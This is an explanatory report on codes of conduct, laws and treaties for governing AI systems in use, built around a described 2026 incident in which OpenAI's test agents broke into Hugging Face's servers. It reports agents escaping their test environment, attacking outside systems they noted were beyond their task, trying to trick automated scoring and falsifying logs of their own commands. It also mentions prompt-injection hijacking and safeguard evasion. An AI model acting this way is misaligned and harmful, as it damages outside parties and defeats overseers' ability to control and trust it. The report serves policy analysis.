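# Codes of conduct for AI researchers, AI safety laws and AI treaties: what they would require and how they would be enforced

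## What does it mean to govern an AI system in use?

AI governance is the set of rules, institutions and practices through which people control how others build and run artificial intelligence. Some rules cover building an AI system, such as which data a developer may collect, how much computing power it may use and what tests it must run. Others apply once people and companies use the system to answer customers, write software or operate other programs on somebody's behalf. Proposals for governing AI systems in use take three main forms. A code of conduct sets rules for the individual researchers who build AI, a law binds companies in a country or in a region such as the European Union, and a treaty binds the states that join it.

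Most of the debate is about general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks, and especially frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

### From training data to daily use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of over 100 independent experts, describes six stages in the life of a general-purpose AI system, and harm can arise at every stage.

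Developers first collect data, much of it from the internet, and filter out duplicates and harmful material. A model can still learn whatever they miss, including private details and dangerous technical knowledge. They then pre-train the model by running tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months while it learns general patterns from the data. Models sometimes develop abilities that nobody predicted.

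In post-training, developers refine the model for its purpose, often through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. This process can also reward behaviour that developers don't want. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a report by ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, describes a model that had to recreate a piece of software. It found a security flaw, copied the original program and received a high reward for it.

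Developers next combine one or more models with other software to make an AI system. GPT-5 is a model; ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access, is a system. A system that lets a model take actions over many steps, such as browsing or running code, is an AI agent. Each new tool increases the damage that a mistake can do. Outsiders can also hijack an agent by hiding instructions in the material it reads. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes this problem.

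The next stage is deployment, which may be internal, for the developer's own staff, or external, for customers and the public. Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, so that anyone can download and run it. In the last stage, developers monitor the system's performance and update it, so the system people use may differ from the one that passed its tests months earlier.

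Testing happens during several stages of this scheme, so it has no stage of its own. Developers alternate between training a model and testing it, and they test again before release. Different companies may also handle different stages. A shop's customer-service chatbot, for example, may run on another firm's model in a third firm's data centre, which makes it harder to say who should have prevented a given harm.

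### Why use needs rules of its own

Tests before release do not reliably predict how an AI system will behave afterwards, so a single inspection may not be enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this difference the evaluation gap. Some tests cover only a narrow set of tasks, and sometimes the test questions have leaked into the training data. Much of the evidence for the gap comes from systems that do well in tests but worse at real work. For safety, the worry is instead that a test will understate what a model can do. The report found that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use and find loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss a dangerous ability.

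Users also find purposes that no tester had in mind. Tens of millions of people now use AI "companion" apps, and a small share of them show signs of increased loneliness. Other users set out to do harm. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, misuse has grown steeply, particularly in cyberattacks and "nudification", which means making fake nude images of real people. Safeguards help, but users can sometimes get round them by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small, innocent-looking steps.

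Agents add a different difficulty because they act directly on the systems they connect to. A chatbot's wrong answer does most of its harm through the person who believes it, and that person has a chance to check it first. An agent can delete a file or log in to a server before anyone has read its output.

Rules on use are less effective for models with open weights. A developer cannot recall weights it has published, and people who download them can remove the safeguards and run the model where nobody monitors it. The decision to publish is therefore the last point at which a rule aimed at the developer can have much effect.

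### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let in three outside investigators, two from METR, which independently evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research. Most of the numbers come from their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

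OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure hacking ability. In each task, a model must break into a given program through one specified security flaw and bring back hidden data as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. It gave them no direct internet access and meant to keep most of them apart from one another. It also switched off some of the safeguards that protect its public products, to find out the most the models could do.

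Many of the tasks may have had no solution. None of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of them before the incident, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from that group. Agents that got stuck began leaving messages for one another on an internal service that supplied them with software, and they reached the internet through the same service. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the other 5% or so were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use. The attacking agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging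 Face breach* (2026).

No person ordered any of this. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the models were looking for the test's solutions. But after going through the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could trick it into passing them. Agents often noted in their reasoning text that attacking Hugging Face fell outside their task, and then joined in. They gained nothing by it, because the scoring check they were trying to defeat did not exist in OpenAI's version of the test.

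These findings have limits. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed the questions in advance, and could remove non-public information from the text. The agreement did not cover whether its safeguards had worked or whether its planned repairs would work. The investigators took no payment, though they used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. They had six days on site and far too much material to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read much of it. They warned that they could not rule out errors or deception in its analysis. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some of the record of their own commands, apparently as small trials of the technique. The rough counts still look reliable because the investigators could check messages against transcripts. How training produced the behaviour is less certain because that explanation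 relies on OpenAI's own review.

There have been other such cases. Anthropic and Meta have both since said that their models hacked real-world systems during pre-release tests, Axios reported. METR had already documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies, according to the news site The Decoder.

### Where use begins

On a narrow reading, the system that attacked Hugging Face was not "in use", because OpenAI was testing it and most of the agents ran on a model that no customer would have bought.

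The narrow reading, however, leaves out systems that companies use only internally. Stix and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, argued that companies will use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else gets them, and that in most of the cases they examined the word "deploy" could cover more than public release. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats it as an open question whether the European Union's main AI law covers systems used only in-house. Internal systems are also harder to oversee. Customers, journalists and competitors all see a public product, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that regulators cannot reliably find out for themselves which internal systems exist or what those systems can do.

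Testing is a harder case than in-house use. An employee who writes code with an unreleased model is clearly using it, but a tester is measuring it and may have to remove safeguards to see the worst it can do. Requiring full product safeguards in every test would therefore defeat the purpose of some tests. But testing can also harm outsiders. Hugging Face suffered the same intrusion that a commercial product could have caused, and Wijk and colleagues thought the filters OpenAI had switched off would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions.

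One way to decide whether a system is in use is to ask what it can reach, regardless of whether anyone is selling it. A test in a sealed environment puts no outsider at risk, but if the environment leaks, outsiders face the same danger as they would from a released system and have the same interest in rules. On this approach, a system is in use whenever people or companies are running it, inside or outside the organization that developed it. Tests are a borderline case, and whether a particular law covers them depends on its wording.

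### Whom the rules bind

Codes, laws and treaties differ in whom they bind, who writes them and what a breach can lead to.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who writes it | What a breach can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher code | Individual researchers and engineers | Professional societies, employers, groups of researchers | Criticism, expulsion or dismissal; legal consequences only if a law or licence backs the code |
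| Law | Mainly companies | Legislatures, with regulators filling in detail | Fines, court orders, limits on selling the product |
| Treaty | States that ratify it, that is, formally agree to be bound | Governments, by negotiation | Responsibility under international law; pressure or sanctions from other states |

Companies also write company codes, which are promises about their own conduct, and model codes, which set out how their AI models should behave. The best-known company promises are safety frameworks, documents in which a developer describes how it assesses and limits severe risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025, but described AI risk management as still largely voluntary, with a few legal regimes beginning to make some practices mandatory.

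People or organisations adopt a voluntary rule by choice and can later drop it. If they break it, they may lose their reputation, a membership or a job. A binding rule applies whether or not they like it, and an authority can act against them if they break it. Either kind of rule can be strict or lenient.

A voluntary promise can also become a legal duty. Suppose a company announces that it will test every new model for a month, then releases one after a week. If the announcement was only a promise, critics can complain and customers can leave. If a law requires the company to publish its testing plan and follow it, a regulator can also fine it. Treaties bind states, so a treaty limit on dangerous AI will usually reach a company only after its government has written the limit into national law. If the government fails to do so, there is no world police force to enforce the treaty.

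One way to judge any of these instruments is by whether its requirements are specific enough to tell compliance from breach. A duty to seal off hacking tests, or to warn the victim of a break-in within a fixed number of hours, is specific enough, but a duty to "develop AI responsibly" is too vague.

In the Hugging Face case, the victim noticed the breach before the developer understood what was happening. One team at OpenAI had seen an agent using an improvised message board in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue. Hugging Face's monitoring caught the intrusion, and the company cut the agents off on 13 July. Three days later, still not knowing whose model was responsible, it made the attack public in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and said that it had reported the matter to law enforcement. OpenAI began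 investigating after an alert on 19 July and connected the two events the next day. A smaller victim with weaker monitoring might not have noticed the intrusion.

Who counts as the offender depends on the instrument. Under a researcher code, the offenders would be the engineers who kept the test running. Under a law, the offender would be OpenAI, and under a treaty, it would be the United States, for what it allowed on its territory. The first official steps in the Hugging Face case were against the company. In August 2026, the Alabama attorney general's office sent OpenAI a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence.

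## What could a code of conduct for AI researchers say?

The engineers who kept OpenAI's test running could have broken a code of conduct for researchers only if it had a rule covering what they did. Several existing texts come close to having such a rule. Two professional societies and several research conferences have adopted codes, and since 2021 a handful of doctors, scientists and theologians have drafted oaths and pledges that AI workers could take. Most of these texts deal with research and design, and few of their rules apply once people are using a system.

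### Codes, oaths and pledges

The most detailed text comes from the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for people in all branches of computing. ACM (2018) sets out general principles such as avoiding harm, then professional duties and extra duties for people who lead others, and ends with a short section on compliance. It mentions machine learning by name once, in a sentence that calls for "extraordinary care" over its risks.

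The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) adopted a code almost identical to ACM's in January 2019. AAAI mainly replaced "computing professionals" with "AI professionals", so AI specialists have their own code, but the text was originally drafted for programmers of every kind. One of the few other changes loosened a privacy rule. ACM's code allows the use of personal information only for legitimate ends and without violating anyone's rights, while AAAI's refers only to the applicable laws and regulations.

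Research conferences also have codes, but they cover fewer people. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, told authors to add a statement on the broader impact of their work. *AI Ethics Statements*, by Ashurst and three co-authors (2021), examines that requirement. The conference adopted a full Code of Ethics in April 2023, which *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics*, by committee chairs Bengio, Luccioni and Raji (2023), describes as an initial version. NeurIPS can refuse to let authors present work that violates the code, but the code doesn't cover an engineer who never submits a paper. *Ethics* (2026), the code of the European machine-learning conference ECML PKDD, has the same limit and is derived from the ACM and AAAI codes.

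The oaths come from individuals and small groups. *Do we need a Hippocratic Oath for artificial intelligence scientists?* (Siafakas, 2021) proposes that students swear one at graduation or when they earn a licence to practise. Siafakas, a professor of medicine in Crete, modelled his text on the oath that Greek physicians swore some 2,500 years ago. *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say* (Suskind, 2025), by a surgeon at the University of Chicago, contains a "Hinton Oath" named after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. *The Oath of Researchers and Developers* (Gams, 2025) lists seven duties for science and engineering as a whole, each with explanations and examples. The computer scientist Bastian Rieck wrote *A Pledge for Scientists* (2026) because too many submissions had swamped another major conference and many participants had used AI irresponsibly. He offered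 the pledge as "a simple social fix" but thought its effectiveness debatable.

In September 2025, the Oxford Collaboration on Theology and Artificial Intelligence (OCTAI) brought together scholars, policymakers and technologists for two days to work on an "Oxford Oath", according to OCTAI's *Looking Ahead* (2025). OCTAI then revised the text over several months of public feedback and opened an accompanying letter for signature. People can take the oath "in the presence of God" or in a secular form.

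| Text | Whom it addresses | Main duties | Rules on systems in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | All computing professionals, including students | Avoid harm, disclose limits, assess risks, stay within one's competence, report dangers | Reassess risks, monitor, patch, tell people whose data has leaked |
| AAAI | AI professionals | Nearly identical to ACM's | Nearly identical to ACM's |
| NeurIPS | Authors and organisers of the conference | Protect research participants and data, consider harms, document models | Safeguards when releasing risky models |
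| ECML PKDD | Participants, organisers and sponsors of the conference | Honest authorship, fair review | None |
| Siafakas | Students and scientists in AI and related fields | Make AI beneficial and safe, weigh consequences, develop no lethal weapons | Bans on some uses, such as cyberwar |
| Suskind | AI engineers | Disclose data sources, avoid deception, weigh risks before deployment | Tools must remain under human control |
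| Gams | Researchers and developers in any field | Limit harm, tell the truth, refuse dubious work, shut out people who break the oath | Precautions against AI "going astray" |
| Rieck | Scientists | Report honestly, check AI output, own mistakes, refuse to build harmful things | None |
| OCTAI | AI scientists, engineers and others in the industry | Be truthful, show restraint, respect human dignity | Work must be "governable" |

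### Duties before release

A code for AI researchers could draw eight safety duties from these texts. Some would be much easier to check than others.

A code could require competence, as one of ACM's rules does under the heading "Perform work only in areas of competence." If a manager asked an engineer with no experience of network security to build a sealed environment for hacking tests, the engineer would have to admit the gap. The employer could then allow time for learning, find someone else or drop the job. But AI engineers don't take a common exam as doctors do, so there is no agreed standard of competence. Outsiders would usually hear of a breach only after an accident, and would then have trouble telling incompetence from bad luck. Most of the oaths leave competence out. Rieck's comes closest, with a promise to learn his tools properly and to verify what AI systems produce, which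 suits a field where AI now does part of the research.

Honesty about what a system can do gets more attention. ACM's rule requires "full disclosure of all pertinent system capabilities, limitations, and potential problems" to "the appropriate parties". An engineer writing up test results would include the failed runs, list the safeguards that were off, and mention any sign that the model had recognised the test. People who can run the same test can catch a false score, but they are much less likely to notice that someone left out an awkward result. Under the wording "appropriate parties", an engineer who told only a manager could claim to have complied.

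The wording on testing before release is broad. ACM requires "comprehensive and thorough evaluations of computer systems and their impacts", and NeurIPS expects researchers to consider whether applications could "cause serious accidents when deployed". Suskind would have engineers ask before deployment who benefits and who bears the risks. A conscientious team could turn this into a written test plan, with a named person who can delay the launch if the results are bad. An outsider could check whether a test report exists and when the team wrote it, but would find it harder to judge whether the tests were hard enough, since none of the texts sets a minimum.

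These wordings also cover the dangers of the finished product but not those of testing it, and at Hugging Face the harm came from the test. Gams comes closest to covering this. One of his examples is a new AI system with a slight chance of "going astray", and he thinks precautions are necessary from the time it is created.

### Duties that continue after release

One sentence in ACM's code fits general-purpose AI unusually well. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, the code requires "frequent reassessment of risk as the system evolves in use", or else the system should not be deployed. Taken literally, this is a severe rule, because the evaluation gap means every frontier model would need regular re-examination for as long as anyone used it. But the code does not define "frequent", so a company could reassess a model once a year and claim to comply.

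Under other parts of the code, professionals should also monitor and patch systems as new security threats appear. Leaders should keep watching how society uses any system that has become part of its infrastructure, and warn users long before ending support for an old system. For an AI team, this could mean reading alerts and user complaints every day, rerunning the safety tests after each update, and giving someone the power to withdraw a feature.

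Of the nine texts, only the ACM and AAAI codes include a duty to keep monitoring a system after release, and AAAI copied its version from ACM. Individual researchers can do only part of this monitoring. A researcher who has moved on to the next model cannot monitor the last one unless the employer provides the time and data. Outsiders cannot tell whether anyone is monitoring it, because the logs stay inside the company. Requiring checks at a fixed interval would help, because an auditor could compare the dates of the checks with the schedule.

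The other most important duty after release is reporting. ACM requires members to "report any signs of system risks that might result in harm" and accepts that they may have to blow the whistle if their leaders do nothing. It also warns that careless reports can do harm, so members should assess the situation first. Under its confidentiality rule, members may reveal confidential evidence of a violation only to "appropriate authorities", which would include a regulator but probably not a journalist.

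Under the code, an engineer who noticed AI agents exchanging messages that nobody had planned would send a written report to someone with the power to stop the test. The code sets no deadline for internal reports, and for data breaches it requires only that the people affected be told "in a timely and clear manner". Outsiders can establish when a company warned the victims of a breach, but they usually learn of a failure to report internally only through a leak, a lawsuit or an investigation.

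### Refusing, publishing and keeping humans in control

Rieck promises to "refuse to build something that I believe would do more harm than good." The ACM code makes a professional's own ethical judgement "the final guide" to whether to take on an assignment. Both rules depend on what the engineer believes, so an outsider could hardly ever prove a breach. An engineer accused of building something harmful could simply say they had thought it was likely to do good.

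A ban on a particular kind of work is easier to apply. Siafakas's oath forbids using AI to develop autonomous, nuclear, biological, chemical or other lethal weapons, though military secrecy would hide many breaches. Gams's oath allows military work unless its harm clearly outweighs its benefits, but forbids fully autonomous weapons for use against people and any decisive role for AI in using nuclear bombs. An engineer working on a missile-defence system could therefore break Siafakas's oath while keeping Gams's.

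Researchers who refuse an order can lose their jobs. Siafakas would have scientists prevent misconduct "even if my life is in danger", which is more than most professions expect. OCTAI is more forgiving in the letter accompanying the Oxford Oath, where it acknowledges the "wide variation in individual agency to effect change or speak out". The law professor Chinmayi Sharma, interviewed in Gosier's *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic ‘Oath’ for Developers* (2026), argues that if AI engineering became a recognised profession, with licences and an ethical code, engineers could object to an order on professional grounds without having to resign. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused his employer and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", as reported in The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). One colleague wrote in a staff chat that they had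 all been saying this.

The duty to publish carefully is probably the easiest to check, because papers are public. Under the NeurIPS code, authors who expose a security flaw should "follow the responsible disclosure procedures of the system owners", which normally means warning the owner and giving them time to fix it. Anyone can ask the owner when the warning arrived. The code also calls for safeguards on models with a high risk of misuse, such as requiring users to accept rules before getting access.

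But the same code encourages authors to release their source code and model weights so that others can check their work. Siafakas would have AI scientists share their knowledge with colleagues to make AI safer, and Rieck promises to share code and data whenever possible. Openness helps others find errors but also helps attackers, and none of these texts gives a rule for weighing the benefit against the risk, which matters most with open weights.

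The last duty is to preserve human oversight. Suskind puts it most bluntly: "I will not create tools that cannot be overseen, controlled, or reversed." OCTAI writes, "I will make my work governable and an enabler of proper human judgement". An engineer could keep either promise by maintaining a working off switch, storing an agent's logs where the agent cannot edit them, and making it wait for approval before it deletes anything. An independent tester with access could check all three. But control is a matter of degree, and "reversed" may be stricter than Suskind intended. Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone, so someone who read her oath strictly would never release an open-weight model.

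Many programmers already write rules of this kind for the AI agents that help them code. *Ethics by Configuration* (2026) examined 40,079 instruction files from 8,893 software projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. It found that 39.4% of the files contained something related to ethics, and that rules about accountability mostly required the agent to stop for human approval. These findings give little evidence of whether the agents obeyed, but they suggest that programmers find "ask a person first" a natural way to put oversight into practice. Rules for a model are different from rules for its makers, though. Microsoft's draft code, for example, would forbid its AI to resist correction or shutdown, according to Khaleej Times' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026).

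### A short oath or a detailed rulebook?

The case for a short oath is that people remember it and feel bound by it. Siafakas credits the Hippocratic Oath's long life to its simple, universal values. He expects an oath to make scientists feel personally responsible, and to protect them from employers who would misuse their work. Suskind describes reciting the physicians' oath with her son at his medical school and feeling that she had joined something larger than herself. Valerie Pasquarella, an environmental scientist, gives a more practical reason in *Do scientists need an AI Hippocratic oath?* (D'Agostino, 2022, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*). She says AI researchers need no licence and may never meet the people their work affects most, so an oath would at least put the community's expectations into words.

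Some of the history behind this argument is shaky. Siafakas writes that most Western medical schools still use the Hippocratic Oath, but D'Agostino reports that most medical schools today don't require graduates to recite it. Both could be true if many schools use modernised versions or make the recital optional. The words "first do no harm" do not appear in the original oath. Siafakas also concedes that the oath did not prevent the Nazi doctors' experiments or the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated.

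Critics in the *Bulletin* went further. John Nosta, who sat on a Google health advisory board, called an oath for technology more of a "feel good" tactic than a solution, and noted that society manages fire through legislation and insurance. Daniel Roy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, found the comparison between medicine and AI "too impoverished" to guide research. People who work on AI also come from fields as different as farming, finance and the military. Siafakas wants one oath for all of them. The investor Spiros Margaris would allow any number of oaths.

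Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, also looks to medicine, but more to its institutions than its oath. In Stanford HAI's interview *Rob Reich* (2022), he compared AI science to a "late-stage teenager" that has discovered its powers before learning restraint. His main example is CRISPR, a technique for editing genes. One of its inventors, Jennifer Doudna, had a nightmare that made her wonder what Hitler would have done with it. She helped bring together researchers and their professional societies, who agreed to a moratorium on editing human eggs, sperm and embryos. A few years later, a scientist edited embryos anyway. Other scientists shunned him, conferences withdrew their invitations, and the Chinese government eventually imprisoned him.

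The CRISPR rule was narrow enough that everyone could see when somebody had broken it, which favours a rulebook over an oath. The scientist could have argued that he had kept a promise to use gene editing for the good of humanity. Biomedical research also has checkpoints where somebody applies the rules. Review boards examine studies on people, and American regulators must approve drug trials. Reich noted that in 2022 AI developers could train and deploy a model however they pleased. He doubted that AI could simply copy medicine's norms, and instead suggested similar checkpoints, such as a review board and a statement of likely harms before release. Stanford had already begun a trial that required researchers to pass an ethics review before receiving certain grants.

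A rulebook has its own weaknesses. One is that it becomes outdated. ACM left its code unchanged from 1992, when the web was new, until 2018, and a rule about AI agents from early 2024 would already look dated. People can also follow a rule literally and miss its purpose. The leaders of ACM's drafting group give the example of a book-reading app that can enlarge its text for people with poor sight, but explains how to do so in tiny print. For these reasons, they describe their code as "not an algorithm for solving ethical problems" and expect professionals to weigh its principles together.

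Detail can also cause trouble when a code takes a position on disputed questions. Gams offers his examples as an improvement on vague codes, and several are useful. But some take sides in arguments about biological sex and gender, and the oath commits its followers to expelling violators from scientific ranks. A safety code with both features could be used to police opinions, and scientists who reject the examples might refuse the whole text.

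The two forms can work together. A short oath could state the purpose, and a separate rulebook could set the deadlines and procedures. A committee could revise the rulebook every year. The ACM already pairs its principles with worked cases, but the cases in its booklet, such as one about destroying a criminal web host with a computer worm, don't cover AI agents.

### What a code would have required at OpenAI

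Staff involved in the Hugging Face break-in made several decisions that a code could have covered, most of them before any agent reached Hugging Face.

The first was to run hacking tests with some safeguards off. A sensible code would allow this but demand stronger isolation whenever safeguards are off. In October 2026, 463 AI experts from 34 countries called on organisations to cut AI models with hacking abilities off from outside networks by default, according to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* (2026). For individual researchers, the rule would be that nobody starts a hacking test until a colleague has tried to break out of the environment and failed. Believing the environment to be sealed would not be enough, since OpenAI's staff had also meant to cut the agents off from the internet.

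Test design also mattered. OpenAI listed "difficult tasks without a safe exit" as one subject of its analysis of the incident. A code could require testers to give an agent an acceptable way to report that it cannot solve a task. That might have helped with the tasks that seemed to have no solution, although the agents might not have used it.

Under ACM's rule on signs of risk, whoever saw the improvised message board in late May should have reported it to someone who could act. It is harder to judge the staff on call on 27 June, who looked at an alarm and let the test continue. ACM's code says people should assess a situation carefully before raising a concern, so the staff may have complied if they did that and honestly thought the danger was small. A stricter rule would require staff to stop the test after any alarm about agents crossing a boundary, until someone outside the team had cleared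 it. Letting the test continue would then have been a clear breach, recorded in the log. At least one more warning sign followed in early July, when agents compromised the service through which they were passing messages and caused an outage, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident (2026).

A duty to report would have achieved little during the attack, because people can report only what they have seen, and OpenAI did not detect the intrusion until days after it had ended. The relevant duty was to monitor the test as it ran. No engineer could follow some 1,200 agents by eye, but the technical report concluded that the system-level guardrails on OpenAI's public products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. A code could therefore require whoever leads a test to keep automated alarms on even when the filters that block an agent's actions are off. An alarm that only alerts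 staff should distort the results much less than a filter would.

ACM's rule against entering other people's computers without authorisation applies to what a professional does. It doesn't cover the break-in at Hugging Face, because AI agents entered the servers and no OpenAI employee did. To cover it, the rule would have to make people answerable for access by the AI systems they run.

Afterwards, the main duties were to warn the victims and to give an honest account. OpenAI informed Hugging Face on 20 July (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*). That was one day after the discovery, but the intrusion had ended a week earlier. Whether the warning was "timely" depends on when to start counting, which ACM's code does not specify and a rulebook would have to. The agents had also used login details that other organisations had accidentally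 exposed online, and OpenAI's staff would have owed those organisations a warning as well.

An honest account also has to be revised when researchers learn more. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first understood the break-in mainly as a security problem and later concluded that its models had resorted to unacceptable methods to solve hard tasks. Rieck's pledge covers this kind of correction, since it commits scientists to revising false conclusions, including errors their tools introduce.

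By late July, employees of the biggest AI companies had signed an open letter urging the US government to slow AI development until safety measures could catch up, according to ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). A code for researchers would apply to a smaller decision closer to their daily work, whether to run the next hacking test. The ACM code leaves that decision to each person's ethical judgement. A stricter code could forbid anyone to restart such tests until a new attempt to break out of the repaired environment had failed.

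## Would researchers follow a code that nobody enforces?

Some would, but the evidence suggests that a written code changes few people's decisions unless someone enforces it. The most direct test is an experiment on the ACM code.

### An experiment with the ACM code

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, gave 11 short cases to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States. Each participant imagined having just joined a fictional company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The others read that it rested on the ACM code, saw a short version of the code and could open the full text. For each case, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

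Most of the cases came from dilemmas that programmers had posted online or from recent scandals. One resembled "Dieselgate", in which Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that cut pollution only when it detected an official inspection.

The code made no statistically significant difference in any case, for students or professionals. In the Dieselgate case, 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code (43%) were willing to write the cheating software, compared with 21 of the 56 who did not see it (38%). The researchers reran the student analysis without the two people who seemed not to have read the code, and still found no difference.

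The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. With about 50 professionals in each group, it could reliably detect only gaps of roughly 27 percentage points or more. In a case about the duty to report a problem, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose one answer, compared with 59% of the others, and the sample was too small to show whether that gap was real. The comparison group had also read about strong ethical standards, so the experiment tested a code against a general appeal to ethics. It measured what people said they would do, with no boss, deadline or penalty involved.

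None of the 19 students who recognised the Dieselgate story would write the software, but 12 of the other 44 would. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways, so knowing the story may not explain the gap. Still, the result is a reason for anyone drafting a code to put real cases, such as the Hugging Face break-in, next to the principles.

Miklian and Hoelscher surveyed 421 software developers in and around Silicon Valley for *A New Digital Divide?* (2025). They asked what the developers would do under pressure to restrict people's freedoms, for example by building a security feature that could help a government watch its citizens. About 74% said they would still build it, and 26% said they would refuse or escalate the matter. The sample was not random and the question was again hypothetical. People tend to present themselves well in such surveys, so real refusals may be rarer.

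In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2020) had about 400 AI engineers each build a program to predict people's performance in mathematics, and randomly varied the engineers' training data, incentives, technical knowledge and reminders about ethics. Biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions. Engineers with better data also worked harder, which accounted for a third of the benefit of better data. The engineers' own scores on a test of implicit bias made no detectable difference. The study concerned fairness rather than safety, but it suggests that what an employer provides can matter more than engineers' attitudes.

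### Codes that employers back up

Researchers have studied codes in ordinary businesses for much longer. *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime* (Schell-Busey, 2009) is a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of earlier studies. Codes had a positive and statistically significant effect on ethical decisions and behaviour, as did enforcement and support from top managers. These effects are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are not necessarily large.

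Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, cites a less favourable meta-analysis, which found that merely having a code had no discernible effect and that codes worked only where organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them. The two analyses disagree about whether a code helps on its own, but both favour enforcement. *Good apples in good barrels* cautions that the evidence for enforcement comes from a limited number of studies. It also reports that conscientious people respond to enforcement more than others do, so penalties may have the least effect on the people who most need them.

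Before fraud destroyed the energy company Enron, its directors waived parts of its code of conduct so that the chief financial officer could profit from deals involving the company, as Schell-Busey recounts. A researcher code that an AI company could waive for an urgent launch would have the same weakness.

### Why medicine may be a poor model

By 2019 at least 84 initiatives had published principles for ethical AI, and many of the principles resembled those of medical ethics. Mittelstadt argued that such principles work in medicine because it has common aims, a professional history, proven methods for turning principles into practice, and accountability, all of which AI development lacks. AI has changed a great deal since then, but more in some of these areas than in others.

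Doctors share the aim of improving their patients' health, and the law obliges them to put patients' interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient, and their employers' main legal duty is to shareholders. Hospitals also have to balance their books, but Mittelstadt argues that strict regulation stops them from sacrificing patients to do so. In 2026 staff at rival AI companies do share some worries, and more than 1,300 of them have signed a joint statement. But even if developers agreed among themselves, they might not represent everyone else. Selling and Strimling (2026) found in *Shaping AI from within* that AI developers' values and political outlook differ significantly from the wider public's.

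Medicine also had centuries to develop its norms, and disasters often sped up the process. The Nuremberg Code followed the Nazi doctors' experiments, and American research rules followed the Tuskegee study. Mittelstadt wrote that AI had not had a comparable moment. The Hugging Face break-in might become one, although it did far less harm than those abuses. *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer, 2025) surveyed 414 people in AI development roles in 43 countries and found that their familiarity with existing norms varied.

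Methods for putting AI ethics into practice have advanced, but few have been shown to work. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann, 2022) describes interviews at three Finnish healthcare start-ups, where developers accepted transparency as a goal but did not formally pursue it. A newer method, still unproven, is for programmers to give AI agents written instructions. *Ethics by Configuration* found that the ethical rules in these instructions mainly concern the people working on the project rather than the public.

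Accountability has changed most, now that several American states have passed safety laws for the developers of frontier models. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the sponsors of three of them called recent hacking by AI agents "a warning shot to us all". But these laws apply to companies. An engineer still needs no licence to build AI in most countries, and someone ACM expels can keep working. Mittelstadt might count these laws as partial progress, because he wanted ethics to deal with organisations as well as individuals. He worried that professional codes draw attention to a few bad employees and away from bad business models.

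His argument is strongest against vague principles such as fairness or dignity, which people can accept while disagreeing about what they require. It is weaker against a narrow rule, such as requiring a colleague to try to break out of a test environment before a hacking test begins. People with quite different philosophies can agree on whether somebody did that, though someone still has to act when an engineer ignores the rule.

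### When somebody else will do the work

*The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai, 2021) explains why even a researcher who agrees with a code may break it. Suppose a team building a hiring tool finds that it discriminates against minorities, and that a fix would make it perform less well. The developers tell their managers, who ignore them or threaten to replace them. Society would be better off if every developer refused to continue, but each one who refuses may lose a job while someone else finishes the tool. The three researchers based the example on developers who had approached them at conferences, often asking whether to risk their jobs.

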